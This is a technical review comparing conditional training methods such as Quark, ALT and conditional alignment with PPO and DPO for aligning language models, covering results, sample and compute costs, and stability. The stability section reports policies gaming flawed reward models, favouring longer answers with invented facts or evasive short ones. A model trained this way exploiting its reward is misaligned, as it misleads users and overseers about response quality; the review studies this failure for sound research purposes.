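Snell and colleagues group conditional training with simpler methods that don't improve their value estimates in repeated steps. In this example, conditional training would also find the best reviews, because all the texts with a reward of 1 begin "The movie wasn't", and a model asked for that reward would begin the same way. ILQL should do better when the best result requires combining good parts of different texts, because a conditional model learns only from each text's total reward.

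The film reviews illustrate an idea and are not a measured comparison with PPO. Baheti and colleagues later compared A-LoL with PPO and several offline methods on four tasks, none of which was sentiment. They left out Quark because it needs additional data manipulation and ILQL because it changes the model's architecture.

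## Results on dialogue and summarisation, and the role of fresh samples

Comparisons on dialogue and summarisation use people, reward models or large language models as judges. Conditional training looks less impressive on these tasks than on toxicity and sentiment, where Quark beat PPO. An offline version of conditional training tied with PPO on dialogue, and Quark lost to PPO on summarisation.

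### PPO and offline conditional training on dialogue

Hu and colleagues compared five 8-billion-parameter models. One had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other four were trained further on the same 100,000 prompts. Three of these used offline methods and trained on the responses that came with the prompts, while the PPO model trained on responses it generated itself. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of each model's answers to 160 prompts from two public benchmarks on a scale of 1 to 10.

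| Further training | Vicuna prompts | MT-Bench prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 |
| Conditional alignment | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 |

Conditional alignment scored higher than PPO on the Vicuna prompts and lower on MT-Bench. The two methods are best regarded as tied, because conditional alignment's average lead of 0.04 is about six points in total over 160 answers, and slightly different ratings on a handful of them would reverse it.

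Filtering and reward weighting both scored below the model with no further training, perhaps because their answers were too short. In one published example, the reward-weighted model was asked whether society should put job creation or technological progress first, and it answered only "Technological progress". GPT-4 gave this answer 4, compared with 8.5 for the conditional model's full paragraph. Some of the training data came from Flan v2, where many answers are only a few words long, and further training may have led the models to imitate them. A conditional model can learn that short answers go with low rewards and avoid them when asked for a high reward.

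Human judges also ranked conditional alignment and PPO roughly equal at the top, but they placed the filtered model above the one with no further training. The filtered model also came out ahead of that model when Hu and colleagues converted GPT-4's scores into rankings, because rankings ignore the size of each difference. It is therefore uncertain whether filtering harmed the model.

The published scoring template has two weaknesses that matter for the tie. It labels each of the five answers with the name of its method, and it shows them to GPT-4 together, with the conditional model's first and PPO's second. GPT-4 is told to ignore the order, but even a slight bias towards the first answer could produce a lead of 0.04.

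The other weakness is that nobody checked whether the answers were true. The human judges considered only richness of content, clarity and friendliness. Asked how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute, the conditional model answered 200 million and cited a report by the International Telecommunication Union. The PPO model answered 70 billion a day, which is about 49 million a minute. At least one of them must be badly wrong, but GPT-4 gave the conditional model's answer 9 for its detail and source, and the PPO model's answer 7 because it didn't tie its facts together. The experiment therefore shows only that the two methods produce answers that look equally helpful.

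### Quark, ALT and PPO on Reddit summaries

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* compares PPO with two online conditional methods, Quark and ALT, on summaries of Reddit posts. All three policies started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, after supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries. The ALT team implemented and trained Quark and ALT itself, but downloaded a PPO model that CarperAI, an independent group, had trained specifically for this task. CarperAI had also published the starting model and the reward model. In the toxicity and sentiment tests, by contrast, Quark's own developers had implemented PPO.

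GPT-4 compared the summaries in pairs, using 1,000 Reddit posts and 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

| Model | Reward-model score | Average length in tokens | Win rate against PPO, Reddit | Win rate against PPO, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2.89 | 31 | not tested | not tested |
| PPO | 3.38 | 68 | n/a | n/a |
| Quark | 3.52 | 49 | 36% | 40% |
| ALT | 3.58 | 46 | 50% | 48% |

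Both conditional methods, Quark and ALT, have higher reward-model scores than PPO. But when GPT-4 judged the summaries, PPO's clearly beat Quark's, and there was no significant preference between PPO's and ALT's.

Length may explain part of the disagreement. PPO's summaries were about 40% longer than Quark's and almost 50% longer than ALT's. Language models used as judges tend to prefer longer text, and the ALT team knew this about GPT-4. To control length, the team limited training summaries to 64 tokens and discarded any that were cut off. Quark and ALT therefore never trained on a summary as long as PPO's average. If GPT-4 prefers longer summaries regardless of quality, PPO's results are inflated, and ALT might win a comparison between summaries of equal length.

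A longer summary can also be better, because it can cover more of the post. GPT-4 may have preferred PPO's summaries because they left out less, and a reader might agree or prefer the shorter version. Comparing only summaries of similar length would show how much of PPO's advantage is due to length, but it would also remove any real benefit of the extra detail. Human ratings of completeness and concision would help to separate that benefit from the effect of length alone.

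The ALT and Quark runs differed only in their labels, so the wording of ALT's labels probably accounts for most of its lead over Quark. Length doesn't explain the lead, because ALT's summaries were slightly shorter.

The reward-model scores are circular in the same way as the toxicity scores, because Quark and ALT trained against the model that later scored them. Human-written summaries also averaged only 2.89, the same as summaries from the model trained to imitate them. A summary that scores 3.5 is therefore rated above the average human-written one, but it may not be better. GPT-4's win rates are a more independent measure because GPT-4 did not supply the reward for any of the three policies, though the win rates may be biased towards longer summaries.

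### Dialogue against other rivals

The ALT team also tested dialogue, but compared ALT with DPO and a reimplementation of SteerLM, not with PPO. The 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia answered opening questions from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted its answers into four categories of helpfulness and harm. Twenty rounds of ALT training increased the number of "Harmless and very helpful" answers by 49% and reduced the number of harmful ones by 50%. The ALT model gave fewer harmful answers than a public DPO model and came close to it overall. The SteerLM version became less harmful partly by becoming less helpful, for example by declining to answer or answering a different question.

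GPT-3.5 Turbo had also supplied ALT's training labels, so the test measured what ALT was trained to do. The DPO model lacked this advantage because it was trained on human preferences. ALT also generated fresh samples throughout training, while DPO used a fixed dataset, so coming close to DPO is not an especially strong result for ALT.

Baheti and colleagues provide some evidence that an offline method can do well on dialogue. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on a similar Anthropic dataset using their method A-LoL, which weights fixed responses by their advantage. A-LoL earned about the same average reward as DPO and produced more varied responses. Human raters found its responses safer and more helpful than those of the baselines, which included PPO and DPO.

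### A stronger PPO

None of these experiments isolates the effect of fresh samples, which researchers have studied more closely with DPO.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, began with a puzzle. DPO often led academic benchmarks, but the best-known commercial assistants at the time used PPO. They suspected that researchers had been running PPO badly, and found three changes that helped it most:

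- rescaling the advantages within each batch
- using large batches
- letting the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of staying frozen.

With these changes, PPO beat DPO in all the study's tests, from dialogue to programming. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4%, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, a 41-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Each model could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. This comparison shows that the PPO model was strong, but it is little help in judging DPO.

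Rafailov and colleagues had found that DPO outperformed PPO on film reviews, so the ranking depends on the task, the PPO settings or both. This makes the tie that Hu and colleagues found less convincing, because they report only one PPO configuration, and a better-tuned one might have beaten their conditional model. Where PPO did beat DPO, the result doesn't show whether its loss or its fresh samples were responsible.

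### The same loss with fixed and fresh text

Tang and colleagues varied only the source of the responses, using four datasets that covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They trained the offline policy directly on the human comparisons. For the online policy, they trained a preference model on those same comparisons and used it to label new responses, so the online policy had no additional human data. They then evaluated each policy against a fixed opponent, treating a separate preference model's judgments as the ground truth.

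At its best, the online policy beat the offline policy on all four datasets, with larger gaps on summaries and helpfulness than on harmlessness and chat. The tuning favoured the offline method, because Tang and colleagues pooled results from many offline settings but used only one online setting.

Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline and online training with settings in between. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on pairs of responses written by a copy of the model. They updated the copy to match the policy after every training step in the online version, every 5, 10 or 100 steps in the semi-online versions, and never in the offline version. They also trained online with GRPO, a critic-free relative of PPO, to compare DPO with a different loss.

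A program checked the mathematics answers, while a reward model scored the chat responses during training. The AlpacaEval column gives length-controlled win rates judged by GPT-4, and the Arena-Hard column gives scores on another chat benchmark, judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Steps between updates of the copy | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
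| Offline DPO | never updated | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | not reported | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

In mathematics, updating the sample-generating copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. In chat, updates every 100 steps made training too unstable, and the model trained with updates every 10 steps scored well below the fully online one on Arena-Hard. Samples can therefore be slightly out of date without much loss, but how out of date they can be depends on the task.

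Online DPO scored higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval but lower on Arena-Hard. Both online methods beat offline DPO by at least 12 points on each benchmark.

Length could have distorted the chat results, because the reward model tended to score long responses higher and the online and semi-online models learned to write them. Lanchantin and colleagues selected their final models by length-adjusted reward, and AlpacaEval makes a similar correction. These corrections may be imperfect, but the mathematics results don't depend on them, because the program doesn't reward length and fresh samples still raised accuracy by 5 points.

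The model improved only on the kind of task it was trained on. Online training on chat alone lowered its accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%.

### Does fixed data lack the right responses?

One proposed cause is limited coverage. A fixed dataset contains only some of the responses a policy could give, so an offline method receives no feedback on the rest. Xu and colleagues use a small example to show what can go wrong for DPO.

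Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which the first response beats the second. If the policy gives them probabilities of a and b, DPO's loss is

loss = ln( 1 + (b / a)^β )

This loss is lowest when b is 0, whatever the value of a. A policy that gives the first response a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9 so has the lowest possible loss, even though nobody has judged the third response. PPO can't reach this policy, because its KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never gives. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach with a reward model learned from the pairs also minimises DPO's loss, but that DPO's loss has other minima that PPO can't reach.

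A real language model gives every response some probability, so the KL penalty only discourages such drift. The penalty still helped in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, although that response was missing from the data. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

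This particular failure should not affect conditional training, because any probability given to an unseen response raises the loss. If the first response carries the "good" label, the conditional loss is −ln a, which is 2.3 when a is 0.1 and 0 when a is 1. Poor coverage instead forces a conditional model to extrapolate when asked for responses better than those in the data.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the gap between online and offline training arises because an online policy, which changes as it learns, produces a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. Neither this wider coverage nor the quality of the responses in the dataset convincingly explained the gap. Offline training improved, however, when they generated the data with a model close to the starting policy. How closely the data resembles the policy's own responses seems to matter more than variety or quality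 alone.

In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, offline DPO fell far behind even though its data came from the starting policy and so matched it perfectly at first. As training changes the policy, it begins to favour responses that were rare in the original samples, and the fixed data provides less and less information about them. Coverage is therefore a plausible cause if it means coverage of the current policy's responses, which only fresh samples can maintain.

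### Is checking easier than writing?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the success of online training is odd from an information standpoint. The usual procedure trains a reward model on human comparisons, then trains a policy on the reward model's scores. Passing the comparisons through a reward model can only lose information about what people want, and text sampled from the policy adds none, so training directly on the comparisons should work at least as well.

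Of the explanations tested in theory and in experiments, the best supported is that checking is often easier than writing. Most people can notice when a summary leaves out the main event, even if they would struggle to write a good one. A reward model therefore has a fairly simple rule to learn, and a limited number of comparisons may be enough. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do best under some simple rule, whereas an offline method has to find a good policy among all those that fit the comparisons, many of which are poor.

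Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, provide evidence for the first half of this explanation. They trained a separate preference model and a DPO policy from the same starting model, on the same pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. A DPO policy implies a preference between any two responses, so they could compare its preferences with the separate model's, using a larger reward model as the ground truth. The separate model's estimated probabilities were closer to the ground truth, and it was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 responses.

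When preference labels were flipped at random, the DPO policy could memorise the meaningless labels, while the separate preference model did no better than chance. This fits the idea that a preference model is limited to simpler rules, which makes it less likely to learn chance patterns in the data.

However, a good checker is not enough to make offline training match online training. Tang and colleagues found that offline policies were better than online ones at telling which of two responses people preferred, but still wrote worse responses. Across their experiments, how accurately a policy judged responses had little relation to how well it wrote them. Lanchantin and colleagues labelled their offline and online data with the same reward model or answer-checking program, and offline DPO still did worse.

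These findings are compatible with Swamy and colleagues' explanation, because it also requires the policy to use the checker in its search. If the checker scores only old samples, it can't correct mistakes that the policy begins to make later. If this explanation is right, fresh samples should help less where checking is as hard as writing, for instance when the answer is a single word.

### Narrowing the gap with fixed data

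If part of the benefit comes from the separate preference model, an offline method could use one too. Zhang and colleagues did this in DP3O, a variant of DPO that first trains a preference model on the fixed pairs, then uses the model's probabilities as softer training targets. Ordinary DPO treats the preferred response as the certain winner. If the preference model gives that response only a 70% chance of winning, DP3O can use a target of 0.7, or a mixture of 0.7 and 1, so close calls influence training less than clear ones.

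The researchers compared DP3O with DPO and with iterative DPO, which generates new responses in three rounds and labels them with the preference model. Their policies had 2.8 billion parameters. The table gives win rates averaged over two sets of opposing responses, with the larger reward model as judge. In two of the three conditions, the researchers flipped some of the training labels.

| Training | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
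|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, after three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With no labels flipped, DP3O closed about half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to iterative DPO's, but it trailed by nearly 5 points, which is as much as it improved on DPO. They acknowledge that learning from fresh responses is probably also part of the explanation. On larger models, DP3O's advantage over DPO was modest. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 17.6%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rates were 19.3% and 18.2%.

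The results with flipped labels show that fresh samples are useful only if the preference model that labels them is reasonably accurate. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat ordinary DPO but fell behind DP3O. At 45%, where the labels contain hardly any information, it got worse with every round, from 19.3% after the first to 11.3% after the third. Each round trained the policy on responses that a bad preference model had rated best. The offline methods also did poorly, but they never generated new text for the preference model to mislabel.

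Other methods change the supervised loss itself. Jiang and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning can be written as reinforcement learning in which the reward is 1/π(y | x) if a response matches the one in the dataset and zero otherwise. The reward for a matching response is 100 if its probability is 0.01, but 2 if its probability is 0.5, so the loss pushes hardest towards the responses the policy is least likely to write. One of the methods they review, DFT, counteracts this by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. Conditional training uses the same likelihood loss with a label added, so the correction could be applied there too. It might be risky with rare high-reward labels, because it would also weaken the signal from good responses that have a low probability under the policy.

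### Fresh samples in conditional training itself

Quark's toxicity ablation is still the clearest controlled test of whether fresh samples help when training with a conditional loss. Training on samples from the improving policy lowered toxicity further than training on samples from the original GPT-2.

Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy also improved when training moved from fixed to fresh responses, but this comparison is less controlled. The online stage followed the offline one, so the policy received more training as well as newer responses.

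Neither experiment involved summaries or open-ended dialogue. The nearest evidence for those tasks comes from Tang and colleagues, who repeated their comparison with a loss that is closer to supervised fine-tuning and doesn't contrast a preferred response with a rejected one. The online version still did better, so the gap isn't limited to losses like DPO's. But this loss has no reward label, and a label might let a model learn more from fixed data than it would by plain imitation.

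Hu and colleagues found that offline conditional training matched PPO without fresh samples, possibly because of the quality of its fixed dataset. The dataset contained responses written by people and by GPT-3.5 Turbo, some of them probably better than anything the 8-billion-parameter policy would have written, whereas PPO trained only on the policy's own responses. If the quality of the fixed responses made up for the lack of fresh samples, offline conditional training would do worse on a dataset that the policy had generated itself.

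An extension of the ALT experiment on Reddit summaries could test this directly. One run would train only on summaries sampled from the starting model, and another on summaries sampled from the improving policy. Both would use the same labels, reward model, length limit and number of training examples. Repeating both runs with the DPO loss would show whether conditional training depends on fresh samples more or less than DPO does.

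## Samples and compute

One method is more sample-efficient than another if it reaches the same quality with fewer samples. But "samples" can refer to several things, and a method can need fewer of one kind and more of another.

| Quantity | What it counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Comparisons or ratings that people make | Labelers' time |
| Prompts | Inputs that the policy responds to | Collecting realistic requests |
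| Responses | Texts that the policy generates for training | Computation for generation |
| Reward queries | Scores from the reward function | Computation, or fees for an outside service |
| Gradient steps | Updates to the policy | Computation for training |
| Hardware hours | GPUs multiplied by the hours they run | Money and electricity |

In ALT's summarisation training, each prompt is a Reddit post. The policy generates 96 summaries of the post, and the reward model scores them with no hand labelling. The policy then trains on ten of these summaries, twice each.

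Gradient step counts are hard to compare without batch sizes. On toxicity, Quark used 8,000 updates of 128 sequences each and ALT used 32,000 updates of 32, so both trained on 1,024,000 sequences. Hardware hours are also hard to compare because GPUs differ in speed.

### ALT's 20% claim

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* claims that ALT matches PPO on summaries with about 20% of the samples. The claim is based on the number of training prompts. ALT used 19,000, about 16% of the 116,000 that PPO used.

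ALT drew 2,048 posts at random in each of ten rounds, 20,480 in total, and some posts came up more than once. If the draws came from the full training set, they would include about 18,800 different posts, which probably explains the figure of 19,000. The PPO figure is close to the size of that training set, which has 116,722 posts according to Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial on this task that uses CarperAI's software.

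The comparison looks different for the other quantities. The PPO column describes the CarperAI model that the ALT team downloaded.

| Quantity | ALT | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons for the reward model | about 93,000 | about 93,000 |
| Different prompts | about 19,000 | about 116,000 |
| Responses generated | 1.97 million | not reported |
| Responses used for training | about 205,000 | not reported |

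ALT had no advantage in human labels, because both methods relied on a reward model trained on the same collection of comparisons.

ALT probably generated more responses than PPO, despite using fewer prompts. PPO's exact count is unknown because the model page, CarperAI's *openai_summarize_tldr_ppo*, has no model card, and the ALT paper gives only the number of prompts. If PPO generated one summary per post, one pass through the training set would have produced about 117,000 responses, and matching ALT's total would have taken almost 17 passes. The PPO reproduction described earlier generated about a million summaries from the same number of posts, roughly half of ALT's total.

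Reddit posts are plentiful and need no labels, so using fewer prompts is a small advantage here. It would matter more to a hospital with only 2,000 real patient questions to train on.

ALT may also have generated more summaries than it needed. The policy never trained on 86 of the 96 summaries of each post. The two that ALT drew at random from the best fifth were, on average, at about the 90th percentile of the policy's output. If ALT had generated only ten summaries per post, the best two would have averaged about the 86th percentile. This would have reduced the total to about 205,000, plus replacements for any summaries cut off at the length limit, and made the best examples only slightly worse, though the paper doesn't test this.

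In the dialogue experiment, where GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied the labels, the team reduced the number of responses per prompt from 96 to 20 to save money. Twenty rounds of 2,048 prompts still produced about 819,000 responses to label, compared with the 3.9 million that 96 per prompt would have produced.

Eight consumer RTX 3090 GPUs could generate all 196,608 summaries for a round in under ten minutes. Training on the selected summaries took three to four hours per round on two data-centre A100 GPUs. Over ten rounds, that is at most 13 hours of RTX 3090 time for generation and 60 to 80 hours of A100 time for training. The paper nevertheless calls data collection the most time-consuming stage, which fits these figures only if scoring took far longer than generation.

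A method that generates more responses can therefore still need fewer hardware hours. ALT may have needed fewer than PPO, but there is no figure for the PPO run. There is also no PPO figure to support the paper's statement that ALT needed fewer training steps.

### Quark's queries and training time

The earlier estimate of about 1.4 million toxicity scores assumes one response to every training prompt in each round, as in the algorithm that Lu and colleagues published. That gives 1.36 million responses, or 1.45 million if the first samples from the original model count as an extra round. These totals come from the published algorithm rather than a log of the run.

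Every response needs a score from Perspective, so query limits can slow training more than the GPUs do. At one query per second, scoring 1.36 million responses would take almost 16 days. The team had to ask Google for larger quotas. Anyone who runs Lu and colleagues' released code for the toxicity task needs their own Perspective key.

Quark scores more responses than it trains on. Each round adds 85,000 scored responses to a pool, then runs 500 updates on only 64,000 sequences drawn from the whole pool. By the last round, 64,000 sequences are less than 5% of the pool. PPO normally trains on every response it scores, often several times. Quark would therefore look more efficient relative to PPO if measured by training sequences than by reward queries.

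Some of the unused responses still help set the boundaries between the reward groups. A smaller random sample could probably set those boundaries almost as well, and Quark might then need far fewer queries.

Lu and colleagues report that Quark's toxicity run took about 100 GPU hours on four Quadro RTX 8000 cards, or about 25 hours of training. They say that Quark has fewer parameters and a shorter training time than PPO. The parameter claim is plausible because a separate critic the size of GPT-2 large would double the number of trainable parameters from 774 million to about 1.5 billion. They don't report PPO's training time, so the difference in speed is unknown. They also don't report how many responses PPO generated.

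Quark's compute use varied a lot between tasks. The sentiment runs, which used the same settings as the toxicity runs, took about 100 GPU hours. Reducing repetition took about 600 GPU hours, although the model was only about a sixth of the size. The repetition run processed 7.7 million training sequences over 60,000 updates.

ALT's toxicity run took about 21 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, or 84 GPU hours. Quark used 100 GPU hours for the same number of training sequences, but the runs used different GPUs, so the difference doesn't show that ALT needs less computation.

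### Nine per cent of PPO's computation

Among the experiments covered so far, only Hu and colleagues directly measured hardware hours for conditional training and PPO. Their offline method, conditional alignment, took 65 A100 hours and PPO took 730, so conditional alignment used about 9% as much computation. The two methods' answers were rated roughly equal in helpfulness.

| | Conditional alignment | PPO |
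|---|---|---|
| Prompts | about 100,000 | the same prompts |
| Responses | about 100,000 existing ones | about 100,000 newly generated ones |
| Sequences per update | 128 | 128 |
| Eight-GPU nodes | 4 | 12 |
| A100 hours | 65 | 730 |

In this experiment, the methods barely differ in batch size or in the number of prompts and responses they use. One pass over the data takes about 780 policy updates with either method. They differ greatly in hardware hours, whereas ALT's claimed advantage over PPO was that it needed fewer prompts.

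Of PPO's 12 nodes, eight were for the policy, two for the critic and one each for the reward model and the reference model. If every GPU was reserved throughout, PPO ran for about 7.6 hours on 96 GPUs and conditional alignment for about two hours on 32. Conditional alignment therefore used a third of the hardware for roughly a quarter of the time, which gives the 9%.

The 65 hours include scoring the dataset with the reward model. The paper says they also include generating responses, but elsewhere it describes the dataset as a sample from existing collections, so it isn't clear what had to be generated. Filtering took 27.5 hours because it trained only on responses with above-average rewards. Reward-weighted regression, which uses every response, took 64 hours.

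The comparison leaves out the cost of writing the offline responses, which came from people and GPT-3.5 Turbo. PPO needs only the prompts for this stage. Developers can get responses for almost nothing from public projects such as Open Assistant and Databricks Dolly, but in a language or specialist field with no such collection, they would have to pay people to write them or pay to generate them with another model.

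The figures also appear to leave out supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training, which both methods need. If these stages added 100 A100 hours to each method, conditional alignment would take 165 hours and PPO 830, so conditional alignment would need 20% as much computation as PPO.

### Where the gap comes from

A rough count of operations shows how much of the gap is inherent in PPO. If one unit is the compute needed to run one response through an 8-billion-parameter model once, computing the gradient takes about two more units, so training the model on a response takes about three.

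| Operation | Conditional alignment | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the response | 0 | 1 |
| Score it with the reward model | 1 | 1 |
| Compute the reference model's probabilities | 0 | 1 |
| Compute the critic's estimates | 0 | 1 |
| Train the policy | 3 | 3 |
| Train the critic | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 10 |

By this count, PPO needs 2.5 times as much computation per response, but Hu and colleagues measured a factor of 11. Longer responses may explain some of the difference, because the PPO policy wrote full answers while some answers in the offline dataset were very short. Lost efficiency probably explains most of the rest.

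The system loses efficiency partly because a model generates text one token at a time, which makes poor use of a GPU unless it works on many responses at once. It also loses time when its parts wait for each other. The reward model can't score a response until the policy has finished generating it, and the policy can't train until its responses have scores. The four parts ran on separate nodes and exchanged data over HTTP.

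Hu and colleagues chose this arrangement, which an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't need, to find problems that would affect models of around 70 billion parameters. They also made only one optimisation to speed up generation, and acknowledge that the system was not as fast as it could be. If PPO had used its GPUs as efficiently as conditional alignment and its responses had been the same length, it would have taken about 160 A100 hours (2.5 times 65), and conditional alignment would have needed about 40% as much computation.

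PPO also doesn't have to keep four complete models in memory. In Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, an early experiment with CarperAI's software, training changed only eight layers of the policy. The policy shared its frozen layers with the reference model, so the system needed only one copy of them. This saves memory and some gradient computation, though a policy with few trainable layers may learn less.

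### Faster generation, asynchronous training and no critic

Hu and colleagues' measurements date from 2023, and three kinds of improvement since then make them a poor guide to how much compute reinforcement learning needs in 2026.

The first is faster generation. The ALT team recommends engines such as vLLM, which manages GPU memory so that more responses fit into each batch. The team's eight RTX 3090s produced more than 300 summaries per second, or 100,000 in about five minutes. Full answers to users' questions are longer, but even if they took ten times as long, generating 100,000 would use about seven GPU hours, far less than the 730 A100 hours of the PPO run, even allowing for the different models and GPUs.

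The second is asynchronous training, in which some GPUs keep generating responses while others train on earlier ones. Suppose generating a batch takes six minutes and training on it takes four, each on its own GPUs. If the two stages alternate, a round takes ten minutes and half the GPUs are idle at any time. If they overlap, a round takes six minutes, or 40% less. Hu and colleagues did not use this technique.

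The drawback of asynchronous training is that the responses come from a slightly older version of the policy. Lanchantin and colleagues found that how much delay training tolerates depends on the task. The possible saving therefore depends on the task too. PPO's probability ratio corrects for some of the mismatch between the two versions of the policy. Quark and ALT don't need this correction, which should make them well suited to asynchronous training.

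The third improvement is to remove the critic, as GRPO and RLOO do. In the count above, this reduces PPO's ten units per response to six, compared with four for conditional alignment. Removing the KL penalty as well would save another unit, because no reference model would be needed. However, GRPO and RLOO generate several responses to each prompt. With four responses, RLOO would need 24 units per prompt, more than twice as many as PPO with one response. It could still use less compute overall if it reached the same quality with fewer prompts.

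Quark and ALT can also use faster generation and asynchronous training, and they have no critic to remove. These improvements therefore mainly narrow the gap between PPO and offline conditional training, which generates nothing. By the rough count, PPO would then use about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much compute per response as offline conditional training, instead of 11 times as much.

Offline conditional training also saves compute when developers need to try several settings, because they can score the dataset once and use it for every run, while PPO has to generate and score new responses each time. Based on the GPU time that Hu and colleagues measured, a developer could train ten conditional models in 650 A100 hours, less than a single PPO run takes.

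## Stability and ways each method fails

A training method is stable if repeating or extending a run gives much the same result. Developers can measure this in three ways. They can repeat a run with different random seeds, which control things like data order and the sampled text, to see how much the score depends on luck. They can change the learning rate, batch size or KL weight to see how sensitive the method is to its settings. They can also compare a run's best score with its last, while tracking KL divergence and text quality, to see whether training collapses.

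A method can pass one of these checks and still produce very poor responses. Baheti and colleagues ran 12 methods on Anthropic's dialogue data, with three seeds each, and scored the responses with a reward model. The table gives the average score and the spread between seeds for some of these methods.

| Training | Average reward | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 44.7 | 51.1 |
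| Further supervised training | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 43.3 ± 3.5 |
| Supervised training weighted by reward | 54.8 ± 0.4 | 42.7 ± 1.1 |
| DPO | 58.6 ± 0.8 | 66.7 ± 5.9 |
| A-LoL with a KL penalty | 57.9 ± 0.3 | 44.0 ± 1.7 |
| PPO | 48.0 ± 0.2 | 16.9 ± 0.6 |

PPO had the smallest spread in reward and the lowest score of all the trained models. Its policies learned to give safe answers about a third as long as the reference model's. Reward rose from 54.8 to 64.0 on prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, but fell from 49.4 to 45.9 on one of the three sets of requests for help. More seeds would probably have given the same bad result. Baheti and colleagues conclude that PPO needs a good starting policy and a well-calibrated reward model.

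The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so a late collapse would not appear in them. A-LoL with a KL penalty lost reward towards the end of training, yet its spread in the table is only 0.3. The spread is also a rough estimate because it comes from three seeds. If it is a standard deviation, a measured value of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 3.

### How PPO goes wrong

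*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* documents a collapse during training with a plain version of PPO. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Chinese prompts and compared its responses with those of the starting model as training went on. Reward scores no longer matched human judgements, because the policy had found patterns that earned unusually high scores without making the responses better. Perplexity, response length and KL divergence from the starting model were better warning signs of the collapse than the reward or the loss.

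The policy can exploit errors in the reward model. Among the Chinese test pairs where the reward model's scores differed most from human preferences, it gave higher scores to responses that were notably longer and contained invented facts. In one pair, the better response correctly introduced a Chinese gymnast in a single sentence, while the worse one gave him a different birthplace and a longer list of achievements. The English reward model gave lower scores to responses that admitted a lack of information. When asked for a recipe for the Iraqi dish kleicha, one assistant requested more details and another confidently described a kind of porridge. The reward model scored the porridge response higher, although people preferred the request for details.

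Training can make responses longer or shorter. A policy trained on a reward that favours detail tends to write more, while the PPO policies trained by Baheti and colleagues learned to give short answers because these were safe.

The critic can also cause trouble, because bad estimates of future reward lead to bad advantages. *Secrets of RLHF* initialized its critic as a copy of the reward model. After 200 training steps, the reward model was about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, but PPO runs that started from the 200-step version did poorly. Accuracy on pairs of finished responses was therefore not enough to show whether a reward model would work in PPO. The experiment doesn't show whether the poor results came from the reward model's scores or from using it to initialize the critic.

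KL divergence from the reference model can grow uncontrollably when the penalty coefficient β is too small relative to the rewards. Suppose a stock phrase raises the reward model's score by 3 points. With β at 0.1, using the phrase increases the total reward as long as it adds less than 30 nats of KL divergence. With β at 0.01, the limit is 300 nats, which allows text quite unlike anything the reference model would write. Multiplying all the rewards by ten changes this tradeoff in the same way as dividing β by ten, so a value of β that works with one reward model can fail with another.

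### Fixes for PPO

*OpenRLHF* (2024), which presents an open-source training framework, lists 11 techniques for stabilising PPO. Several limit the harm a poor critic can do to the policy. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model and has a higher learning rate than the policy, which is frozen at first to give the critic time to improve. The ratio of the critic's learning rate to the policy's differs a lot across published work. It was 18 in the PPO run by Hu and colleagues and 3.3 in the *Secrets of RLHF* experiments.

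Other techniques deal with scale. Normalising the rewards makes β's effect more consistent across reward models. Normalising the advantages controls the size of the updates but doesn't change the balance between reward and KL penalty, because the advantages already include the penalty. *OpenRLHF* calculates the advantages' mean and standard deviation across all GPUs. If one GPU held advantages of 2 and 3 and another held −3 and −2, normalising on each GPU separately would give the 3 and the −2 the same value.

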